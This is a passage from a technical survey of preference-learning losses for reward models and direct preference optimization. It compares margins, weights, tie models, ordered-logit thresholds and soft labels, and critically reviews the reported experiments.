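With the fine-tuning loss included, the preference distances hardly changed the score, raising it by 0.3 points in two cases and lowering it by 0.4 in the third. Without the fine-tuning loss, they raised it by 7 points for pairs and by 27 and 25 points for lists.

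Song and colleagues think the distances help by identifying lower-ranked responses that are nearly as good as the winner, which the model should not learn to avoid. The much larger effect on lists also fits the other explanation, that unequal multipliers act like a fine-tuning loss. That can't explain the 7 points on pairs, where the multipliers are equal, but their overall scale might. PRO's scores are averages per token, so a score gap of 3 means that the preferred response is e^3, or about 20, times as likely per token. Forcing such a gap could easily ruin a language model's prose, and a multiplier above 1 would let the loss level off at a smaller gap. Again, a constant multiplier would have tested this.

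The distances in the two experiments also came from different sources. PRO's came from a reward model, whose gaps may be wrong, while MAPLE's came from people who rated translations against written definitions. This may partly explain why distances helped in MAPLE even alongside a fine-tuning loss.

### Weighting by grade in HelpSteer2-Preference

A weight outside the sigmoid avoids most of these complications. It doesn't change the noise model, and the loss still depends only on score gaps, so it cannot favor higher scores overall. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) introduced this method as Scaled Bradley-Terry, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Despite the name, it uses a weight and not a scale in the terms used here. Giving a pair a weight of 3 is like including it in the dataset three times.

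They compared it with the plain loss and with margins of 1, 2 and 3, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 6,766 pairs each time. They ran the comparison starting from the ordinary Llama model, and again starting from a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. That reward model scored 93.0 on RewardBench before training on any preference pairs.

| Loss | RewardBench, ordinary start | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench, better start |
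|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 |

The middle columns show three of the benchmark's four categories for models with the ordinary start. All three models scored about 98 in the fourth, easy chat comparisons. The weighted loss gave the best overall score from both starting points, and it was the only loss that improved on the better starting model. From the ordinary start, the margin loss matched the plain loss overall, but only because a large gain on safety offset lower scores on difficult chat questions and reasoning.

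Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing the sizes of the losses. When a "much better" pair has a score gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that the high margin loss could move the model away from a correct prediction, since the pair is already correctly ordered. This seems doubtful, because the gradients with respect to the gap are similar in size, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the weighted loss, and training on either loss widens the gap. Misordered pairs offer a better explanation. At a gap of −3, the weighted loss has a gradient almost three times as large as that of the margin loss, so it does much more to correct serious mistakes.

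Wang and colleagues also argue that weights make training more robust to wrong labels, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. If so, the grades may have helped partly because they indicated how reliable each label was. A strong preference recorded the wrong way round would do three times the damage, but such errors should be rare, particularly after the team removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

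This test is better than the one on MAPLE in that the improvement is unlikely to come from a larger average weight. The team used AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, so tripling the loss of every pair would have changed almost nothing. The improvement could still come from something other than the meaning of the grades. Shuffling the same weights among the pairs would have been a useful control.

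The differences are also small enough to treat with caution. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates and reported the saved model with the highest RewardBench score from a short list, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to evaluate them. When they later removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the best weighted model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. That 0.4-point drop is a third of the weight's advantage over the plain loss from the ordinary start, and more than half of its 0.7-point advantage over the margin from the better start.

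The source of the preferences mattered about as much as the loss. Wang and colleagues also trained the better starting model on weighted pairs derived from separate helpfulness ratings. It scored 92.9, slightly below its starting score, compared with 93.7 when trained on preferences that annotators had graded directly.

### Weights that go by the name of margins

Authors do not use "margin" and "weight" consistently, which makes it easy to credit the wrong method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a baseline called Bradley-Terry with margin, but its formula multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 instead of subtracting a margin from the score gap. In tests on 500 role-playing questions, this baseline scored 64.2, compared with 63.5 for plain Bradley-Terry. When the training data also included general conversations, the scores were 67.9 and 66.3. The gains from weighting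 are modest, and they are not evidence for the margin used in *Llama 2*.

A quick way to tell the methods apart is to calculate the loss for two responses with equal scores. The plain loss is 0.69. A scale of 3 leaves it unchanged, a weight of 3 raises it to 2.08, and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.05.

The choice of weights is also rather arbitrary. The strongest preference counts three times as much as the weakest in one paper and ten times as much in the other. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that neither margins nor weights are based on any account of how people assign grades, so developers have to set the numbers by hand and reset them whenever a dataset uses a different number of grades or defines them differently. Afsharrad and colleagues prefer to estimate the score gap for each grade from the data.

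## Models that predict the grade itself

Margins, scales and weights all modify a loss designed for two outcomes. A model can instead assign a separate probability to each grade an annotator can choose, such as "much better", "slightly better" or "no preference". Maximum likelihood then estimates both the scores and how each grade relates to the difference between them.

### Ties

The simplest case has three answers: A is better, B is better, or neither is. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper explained ties by supposing that people can't perceive very small differences. Say a person perceives the score gap Δ plus logistic noise, as in Bradley-Terry, and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. Then

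P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

and ties get the remaining probability. With α = 0 this is Bradley-Terry.

Davidson's model of 1970 keeps Luce's rule that the odds of A winning against B winning equal the ratio of their strengths. It also makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(A wins) = p_A/(p_A + p_B + 2ν√(p_A p_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(p_A p_B)/(p_A + p_B + 2ν√(p_A p_B))

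The constant ν sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used both models with α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time:

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
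| 3 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

The choice of model matters when ties are common. In an earlier example, 8 people preferred A, 2 preferred B, and 90 found them equally good. For comparison, Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the answers of 303 students asked whether they would rather spend a semester in London or Paris. London got 186 votes, Paris got 91, and 26 students had no preference. The estimated score gaps are:

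| Votes for A, tie, B | Ties as half wins | Rao-Kupper | Davidson, or ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 90, 2 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 186, 26, 91 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

With few ties, the methods nearly agree. With 90% ties, the estimate depends mostly on what one assumes a tie means.

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that, when forced to choose, people who see a tie pick at random. They prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training then underestimates the reward gaps. With α = log 3, true gaps of 1 and 3 are estimated as 0.77 and 2.54. If people instead follow whatever faint impression they have, Rao and Kupper's account reduces to Bradley-Terry, and the estimated gaps are correct.

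Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction that works like a margin whose size depends on the current gap. As they describe it, however, the correction subtracts a bias that is negative for a correctly ordered pair. This increases the gap inside the loss, so training would shrink the learned gaps further instead of restoring them. The correction raised the pairwise accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model from 53% to as much as 60%, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the gaps improved.

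Chen and colleagues tested the tie models in DPO, mainly on translation. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. Policies trained on the same pairs with either tie model performed about as well as those trained without ties and stayed closer to their starting point.

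The ties also changed the score gaps. On held-out data with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave those pairs an average gap of 8.2, but its gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2. It scored one of two nearly equal translations far above the other, more or less arbitrarily. With Rao and Kupper's model, the average gap on clear pairs was 2.9 and the standard deviation on tied pairs was 1.3. The gaps on ties shrank much more than the gaps on clear pairs, so the model did not simply rescale all the gaps by the same factor.

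### From ties to grades

Adding more thresholds gives more grades. Cattelan credits Agresti (1992) with adapting this method, the ordered logit model, to comparisons. Each grade covers an interval of perceived differences, and its probability is

P(grade) = σ(Δ − lower threshold) − σ(Δ − upper threshold)

Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, with the same thresholds in the negative direction. The model then predicts:

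| Grade for A against B | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Better | 13.5% | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| Slightly better | 19.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| No preference | 24.5% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Slightly worse | 19.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Worse | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Much worse | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

At a gap of 2, for example, the probability of "better" is σ(0.5) − σ(−1) = 0.622 − 0.269, or about 0.354, so a pair with that grade has a loss of 1.04. The pull on the gap is

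1 − σ(Δ − lower threshold) − σ(Δ − upper threshold)

which at a gap of 2 is +0.73 for "much better", +0.11 for "better" and −0.44 for "slightly better". Plain Bradley-Terry pulls all three up by 0.12. The pull for "better" reaches zero at a gap of 2.25, halfway between its thresholds, and turns negative beyond that. A margin or a positive weight can never pull a gap down because the preference was too weak to justify it.

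If everyone chooses "slightly better" in the typo comparison and "much better" in the dangerous dose comparison, the best-fitting gap is 1 for the typo and well above 3 for the dose, whereas Bradley-Terry would treat the two alike. The fit is imperfect, since the graded model predicts that only 24% of people would choose "slightly better" at a gap of 1, but the gaps are in the right order.

Training can adjust the thresholds along with the scores, so the steps between grades don't have to be equal. If annotators use "much better" freely, its threshold falls. The basic model still applies the same thresholds to every annotator. Cattelan describes versions in which the thresholds differ between people or groups, which would help with annotators who avoid the ends of the scale.

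Another option is to model the odds between neighboring grades, which gives Davidson's model when there are three possible answers. The generalized Bradley-Terry model from the discussion of scaling has the same form.

### A margin as a threshold

In this model, the margin loss −log σ(Δ − m) is the negative log probability of *at least* a given grade, where m is that grade's lower threshold. The margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in *Llama 2* are therefore hand-set thresholds, and the loss for a pair marked "better" uses the probability of "better or significantly better". The margin loss is identical to the ordered logit loss for the top grade, but it omits the upper threshold for the others, so it keeps widening gaps that are already large enough.

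A developer has to set margins by hand because training would lower an adjustable margin without limit, since lowering m always lowers the margin loss. In the ordered logit model, however, lowering the threshold for "better" makes "slightly better" less probable, so the pairs graded "slightly better" keep training from lowering the threshold indefinitely.

Chen and colleagues point out that DPO with a fixed margin has the same loss on pairs with a winner as Rao and Kupper's model of ties, but lacks that model's term for tied pairs. Leaving out that term inflates the estimated gaps. Suppose the true gap and the tie threshold are both 1, so 50% of people prefer A, 12% prefer B and 38% call a tie. Fitting all the answers, including ties, recovers the gap of 1. Dropping the ties but keeping a margin of 1 gives a gap of 2.2.

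### Soft labels

A developer can also turn each grade into a probability and keep the Bradley-Terry model. If z is the label for A against B, the loss is

loss = −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ)

An ordinary label z is 1 or 0, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. Training pushes the score gap Δ in proportion to z − σ(Δ), so a label of 0.75 moves the gap toward log 3, or about 1.1, whether it starts above or below that value.

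Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, consider this valid if the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. For example, if 80% prefer A, annotators could answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. The paper calls this condition "wisdom of the crowd". To help annotators meet it, the paper suggests telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response.

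Under this condition, finer labels and plain choices have the same expected loss for every reward model, so with unlimited data they lead to the same scores. The advantage of finer labels is that they contain less noise. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity relative to plain choices. This complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

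The condition thus defines a grade as a forecast of how many people will agree with the preference, so an annotator who followed the suggested wording would give the typo comparison the top grade. If annotators instead mark the clean copy "slightly better" because the typo hardly matters, the average label is 0.75 although 99% prefer the clean copy. This breaks the condition, but it gives the comparison a gap of 1.1 instead of 4.6, which is probably closer to what a developer wants.

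The experiments used a best case in which the condition held by construction. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset, and the team drew labels at several levels of detail from it. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label. The average accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion |
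|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. The kind of label changed accuracy by at most half a point on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

In a second test, the team kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. RewardBench accuracy showed no clear pattern up to 75% ties, but the log loss against the large model's probabilities fell sharply. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss dropped from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama. A loss of 6.48 requires very large score gaps, so the ties seem to have improved the sizes of the gaps far more than the order of the responses. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

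Liu, Pan and colleagues object that Rao and Kupper's model needs an extra constant and would need several more for finer grades. The objection is weaker if the thresholds are fitted to the data, as in the ordered logit model.

### A distribution over ratings

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), the main subject of *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, grades single responses instead of pairs. It prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads the probability of each digit from the model's existing output layer. These nine probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, describe the response's quality, and the average rating, weighted by these probabilities, is its score.

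To train on a comparison, the method treats the two ratings as independent draws and maximizes the probability that the preferred response gets the higher one. For a scale of only three ratings, suppose the model predicts:

| Rating | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% |

The preferred response gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, so the loss is 0.56. The scores are 2.5 and 1.9. Equal ratings, which have a 30% probability here, increase the loss, so training moves the two distributions apart.

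A second technique, Region Flooding Tuning, adds quality labels to the method, which so far uses only choices. It assigns ratings of 1 to 3 to "bad" responses, 4 to 6 to "normal" ones and 7 to 9 to "good" ones, and rewards the model for putting the probability in the right bands. Strict bands would give no incentive to prefer a 9 to a 7, so the technique widens the permitted region. Preferring a good answer to a bad one now implies a larger rating gap than preferring a good answer to a normal one. The scale is still set by hand, with equal steps between the bands.

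The team trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 130,000 pairs. Without quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier system in the comparison. When the team changed only the loss, using Bradley-Terry's instead, scores fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. This drop is a better estimate of the rating distribution's contribution, because the systems in the first comparison also differ in base model and data.

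Quality labels had mixed effects. They raised scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, but lowered RewardBench scores by 0.2 to 2.4 points at all four model sizes. The team attributes the drop to noise in the general labels, which came mostly from an AI system. More careful human labels for role-playing data raised the overall role-playing score from 64.3 to 65.4, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when the training data also included general conversations. Without the labels, OPRM scored only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than the paper's Bradley-Terry with margin baseline, which used graded information.

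The labels also made the model's confidence more accurate. When the team sorted RewardBench responses into bad, normal and good, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Some improvement was to be expected, since the model had been trained on those same three categories.

### Learned thresholds against margins and weights

Afsharrad and colleagues made the most direct comparison between learned thresholds and hand-set numbers. They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, both with seven grades from −3 to 3. The baselines were graded margins, graded weights and soft labels.

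Their main method is the ordered logit model with symmetric thresholds, so that "much better" and "much worse" start equally far from zero. They also tried thresholds that could differ in the two directions, and an "all-threshold" loss that adds up a separate log loss for every threshold. (As printed, the formula for that loss treats a tie and "slightly better" identically, which may be a misprint.)

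Learning the thresholds still leaves a number to set by hand. If a model can place each training pair in the right interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, so they can keep growing. The team therefore added a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds, and chose λ between 0.1 and 5 depending on the model and dataset.

The overall scores on RewardBench were:

| Data and model | Margin | Weight | Soft labels | Symmetric thresholds |
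|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| Average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 |

On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for distraction by style, they were:

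| Data and model | Margin | Weight | Soft labels | Symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
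| Average | 62.8 | 62.0 | 59.9 | 63.8 |

Symmetric thresholds beat all three baselines in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Their average lead over the best baseline was a little under 2 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench. Their largest lead over margins on HelpSteer2 was on RewardBench, where they scored 84.3 against 80.2. But with Mistral and HelpSteer3, margins scored higher on RM-Bench, 62.0 against 60.1.

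Each result comes from a single training run, and there are signs that runs vary a lot. Letting the thresholds differ in the two directions adds only three numbers to a model with billions of parameters, but it lowered the average by more than 3 points on both benchmarks, which put it below the average for margins. The thresholds also sometimes jumped during training. The team excluded models saved during those jumps but applied no such filter to the baselines.

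The tables also leave out plain Bradley-Terry, so they can't show whether using the grades helped. An appendix includes it only for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. There, plain Bradley-Terry ranked 433 RewardBench pairs incorrectly, compared with 282 for symmetric thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues emphasize that the average score gap on these errors also fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. But the two sets of scores may have different scales, because the penalty on thresholds keeps the scores small and nothing comparable limited the Bradley-Terry scores. Multiplying every Bradley-Terry score by 0.13 would produce the same 87% reduction without changing any rankings. Dividing the average gap on incorrect pairs by the average gap on correct pairs would have given a fairer comparison.

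A better test of the method is whether it can predict the grades themselves. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, Llama with symmetric thresholds predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. Guessing evenly among seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time. The team also fitted thresholds to the finished baseline models:

| Method | Exact grade, training pairs | Exact grade, held-out pairs | Within one grade, held-out pairs |
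|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric thresholds | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn scores and thresholds together. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the baselines, because they fitted the baselines' thresholds on the same pairs used to train those models. Score gaps are usually wider on training pairs than on new ones, so the thresholds were probably too far apart for the held-out data. Fitting them on a separate set of pairs would have been easy and might have narrowed the difference.

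The team also trained the model on deliberately damaged HelpSteer2 grades. Replacing half the grades with random ones lowered the RewardBench score from 84.3 to 75.7. But when they moved every grade one step up or down at random, which never reverses a preference, the score was 84.6. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to annotators misjudging the strength of a preference. It also suggests that RewardBench accuracy depends mainly on the direction of the preferences and very little on the exact grades. Moving a quarter, half or three quarters of the grades gave scores of 82.8, 82.9 and 80.8. Since moving all of them did not lower the score, these dips are probably chance variation between runs. The largest dip, 3.5 points, is close to the method's 4.1-point lead over margins.

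## Preference distances in direct preference optimization

A margin in a reward model changes only the scores, and a developer can still rescale those scores or adjust β before a policy learns from them. DPO has no such intermediate step. Its score is β log(π/π_ref), so a score gap of Δ means that training has multiplied the policy's odds of writing the preferred response rather than the rejected one by exp(Δ/β). A loss that demands a gap of 1 or 3 therefore demands these factors:

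| β | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 490 million | 10^26 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 trillion |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 |

The factors for β = 0.1, a common setting, are very large, but they apply to whole responses. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and accounts for the entire change, a gap of 1 makes each token about 5% more likely, and a gap of 3 makes each about 16% more likely. In a 10-token answer, a gap of 3 would make each token 20 times as likely, which is impossible for any token with a probability above 5%. Most of the change then has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

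Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that a policy should imitate both responses if both are good and forget both if both are bad. The distance between the ratings doesn't distinguish these cases, because ratings of 9 and 7 differ by as much as ratings of 3 and 1.

### Five changes to the loss

The main designs differ most in how they treat near-ties and wrong labels. Take a near-tie whose ratings differ by d = 0.5 and whose current score gap is 1. Then take a mislabeled pair with a recorded distance of 3, in which the policy scores the recorded winner 3 lower than the loser. The last two columns give the pull on the gap, which is negative when training narrows it:

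| Method | Loss | Near-tie | Mislabeled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| ODPO | −log σ(Δ − m), with m = log d | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| MMPO | −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ), with z = σ(γd) | −0.11 | 0.91 |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/2)² | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| SimPO | −log σ(Δ − m), with a fixed m and per-token scores | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| MADPO | −w log σ(Δ), with w from a reward model | 0.31 | 0.0001 |

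The example uses γ = 1 for MMPO and m = 1 for SimPO. For MADPO, it assumes the reward model's own gaps are 0.1 and −3. IPO's pulls are in different units, so only their relative size matters.

### The same gap for every pair

Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target of 1/2 for every score gap. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 148, whether the rejected response contains a typo or a dangerous dose. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) describes this target as uniform, which is true when each pair has one judgment. If many people judge a pair and a share p prefers A, the gap that minimizes the loss is p − 1/2. A 75% majority therefore gives 0.25, and a unanimous vote gives 0.5, where DPO's gap would be unlimited. IPO's weakness is that the gradient from a mislabeled pair grows as the policy more strongly favors the correct response.

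SimPO drops the reference model and uses (β/|y|) log π(y | x) as the score, where |y| is the number of tokens. *ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that SimPO divides by length because, without the reference model, differences in length would otherwise dominate the scores. SimPO then subtracts a fixed margin from the difference between the two scores. With β = 2 and a margin of 1, the preferred response reaches the margin when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the other response's. If both responses have 200 tokens, the model is then e^100 times as likely to generate the preferred one. A near-tie has to meet the same margin as a clear preference. For a mislabeled pair, the margin increases a gradient weight that is already close to its maximum.

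### Gaps that follow the ratings

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a margin that grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores. Their method, ODPO, is the graded margin from *Llama 2* applied to a policy, except that they usually take the logarithm of the difference. With m = log d, the loss simplifies to

loss = log(1 + d × e^(−Δ))

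A difference of 1 gives ordinary DPO. Smaller differences give a negative margin, and as d approaches zero the pair stops affecting training.

In their first experiment, weakening the pull of near-ties probably mattered more than requiring larger score gaps. They trained GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying scores from 0 to 2. Two reviews with opposite sentiment differed by 1 to 2 points, so their margins were between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by less than 0.5, so their margins were below −0.69. For a difference of 0.05, the pull at a score gap of zero is 0.05, compared with 0.50 in DPO. Using the plain difference as the margin, which is never negative, also beat DPO, but the policy had to move much further from its starting point to reach the same reward. At a reward of about 0.8, its KL divergence was about 1, compared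 with 0.4 when the margin was the logarithm of the difference.

Amini and colleagues compared the methods across many values of β to find the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. On movie reviews, ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity while ODPO cut it almost by half, but with 10,000 pairs DPO reduced it nearly as much as ODPO. In each task, they used the same classifier to set the distances and evaluate the results.

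Their summarization test used distances from human ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at each of five sampling temperatures, and ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the advantage is small and uncertain.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the distance into a soft label, as other researchers have done for reward models. Their method, MMPO, gives each pair a target probability of σ(γd), where γ is a tunable constant. The loss is lowest at a gap of γd, so training narrows the gap of a near-tie if it has grown too wide. A wrong label does little harm if its recorded distance is small, but if the distance is large, MMPO trains the model to prefer the wrong response almost as strongly as DPO does.

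The team trained models on two datasets and tested them on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had also rated the training responses. In SHP, the distances came from Reddit users' votes:

| Starting model | Data | Before | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
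| Gemma, 2 billion | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains were much larger with votes than with GPT-4's ratings. Votes are noisy, and running DPO on them made the larger model worse. When Kim and colleagues dropped the SHP pairs with score differences of 5 or less and ran ordinary DPO on the remaining 57%, the model scored 7.08. Filtering recovered about 80% of MMPO's advantage, which suggests that the distance helped mainly by identifying unreliable labels. On UltraFeedback, filtering lowered the score to between 6.93 and 7.07, and giving every pair the same softened label lowered it to 7.12. Varying the softness by pair scored higher, but it beat plain DPO by only 0.13 points, and the table has no error bars.

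MMPO also made the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence more accurate. On preference pairs from older datasets, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and its accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

Khorasani and colleagues later combined several of these ideas by subtracting a graded margin and dividing by a noise level that the model learns for each prompt. They tried dividing only the score gap, Δ/s − m, and dividing the whole difference, (Δ − m)/s. The second version, with scores normalized by length, won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with a matched DPO model on two sets of test prompts. Since the margin, the noise level and the length normalization changed together, these figures don't show how much the margin contributed.

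### Letting a reward model set the strength

Rho's method, MADPO, needs no graded labels. It trains a reward model on the same choices as the policy, takes the reward model's gap h for each pair, and multiplies the DPO loss by

w = σ(c × h)/σ(h)

The factor c is above 1 when h is close to zero and below 1 when |h| exceeds a threshold τ. If the reward model is right and people have judged a pair many times, the policy's best gap when |h| is below τ is c × h instead of h. MADPO therefore widens the gaps for subtle preferences, whereas a graded margin widens them for strong ones.

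With a single label per pair, the weight mostly works as a filter. It cannot exceed 2, but it can fall almost to zero when the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. With c = 4, the weight is 1.34 for a pair with h = 1, 0.07 for h = −1, and 0.0001 for h = −3.

When h is far below zero, where c is less than 1, the formula would give very large weights, so Rho resets the weight to 1 whenever h is at or below −τ. The reset kept the gradients stable in a stress test with 30% of the labels deliberately inverted. Oddly, it also means that MADPO ignores moderately implausible labels but gives the least plausible ones full weight.

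The reset also undoes most of the intended damping of easy pairs, which works by giving extra weight to the rare judgments that favor the usually rejected response. For h = 10 and c = 0.5, the policy's best gap should be 5, but with the reset it is 9.99. For any c, the reset keeps the best gap within log 2 (about 0.69) of h.

The experiments fit this analysis. Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human choices between summaries, and a language model judged the results on 1,000 held-out examples. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 points against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch of pairs. Rho also compared plain DPO and each half of MADPO with the untrained Qwen model. The margin was 42 to 45 points for plain DPO, 48 to 52 for the damping half alone, and 80 to 83 for the amplifying half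 alone.

The gain required no new human judgments or stronger scorer, because the reward model learned from the same choices. The dataset also contained annotators' confidence ratings, which Rho used to select pairs but did not test as distances, though that comparison would have been informative.

Other methods use only the policy's own gaps. In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) remove pairs that the starting model gets wrong and that training makes worse, and penalize gaps below the median. They report average gains of 3 to 5 points in win rate on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. But a policy's gap reflects what it has learned so far, and the penalty widens small gaps even when the two responses are almost equally good.

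### Three losses for rating gaps

Viano and colleagues study data in which each pair has both a preferred response and a rating gap g, the preferred response's rating minus the other's. Their first method, rating DPO (RDPO), adds the ratings to the objective that DPO starts from. The policy now maximizes

average of r(x, y) + (β/β_1) × rating(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the constant β_1 is small when the developer trusts the ratings. The best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β + rating/β_1). Solving for r and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

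loss = −log σ(Δ − (β/β_1) × g)

This is a graded margin with a different justification. The ratings move the policy by a set amount, and the comparisons determine how much further it should move. If an annotator prefers the response with the lower rating, g and the margin are both negative. The probabilities of the two possible choices therefore add up to 1, unlike with the margins in *Llama 2*.

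The derivation also shows that RDPO counts the same evidence twice if the ratings and the choices reflect the same preferences. Suppose the ratings equal the true scores and β = β_1 = 0.1. The best policy is then the one DPO would reach with β = 0.05, so some of the difference between the methods could come from a weaker KL penalty. Running DPO with a smaller β would test this.

Rating IPO (RIPO) makes the same change to IPO. Its target gap is 1/2 plus the margin, so a near-tie still gets a target of about 1/2.

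The third method, maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO), treats a rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true score gap, with normally distributed errors of variance V. The loss is

loss = −log σ(Δ) + (g − Δ)²/(2V)

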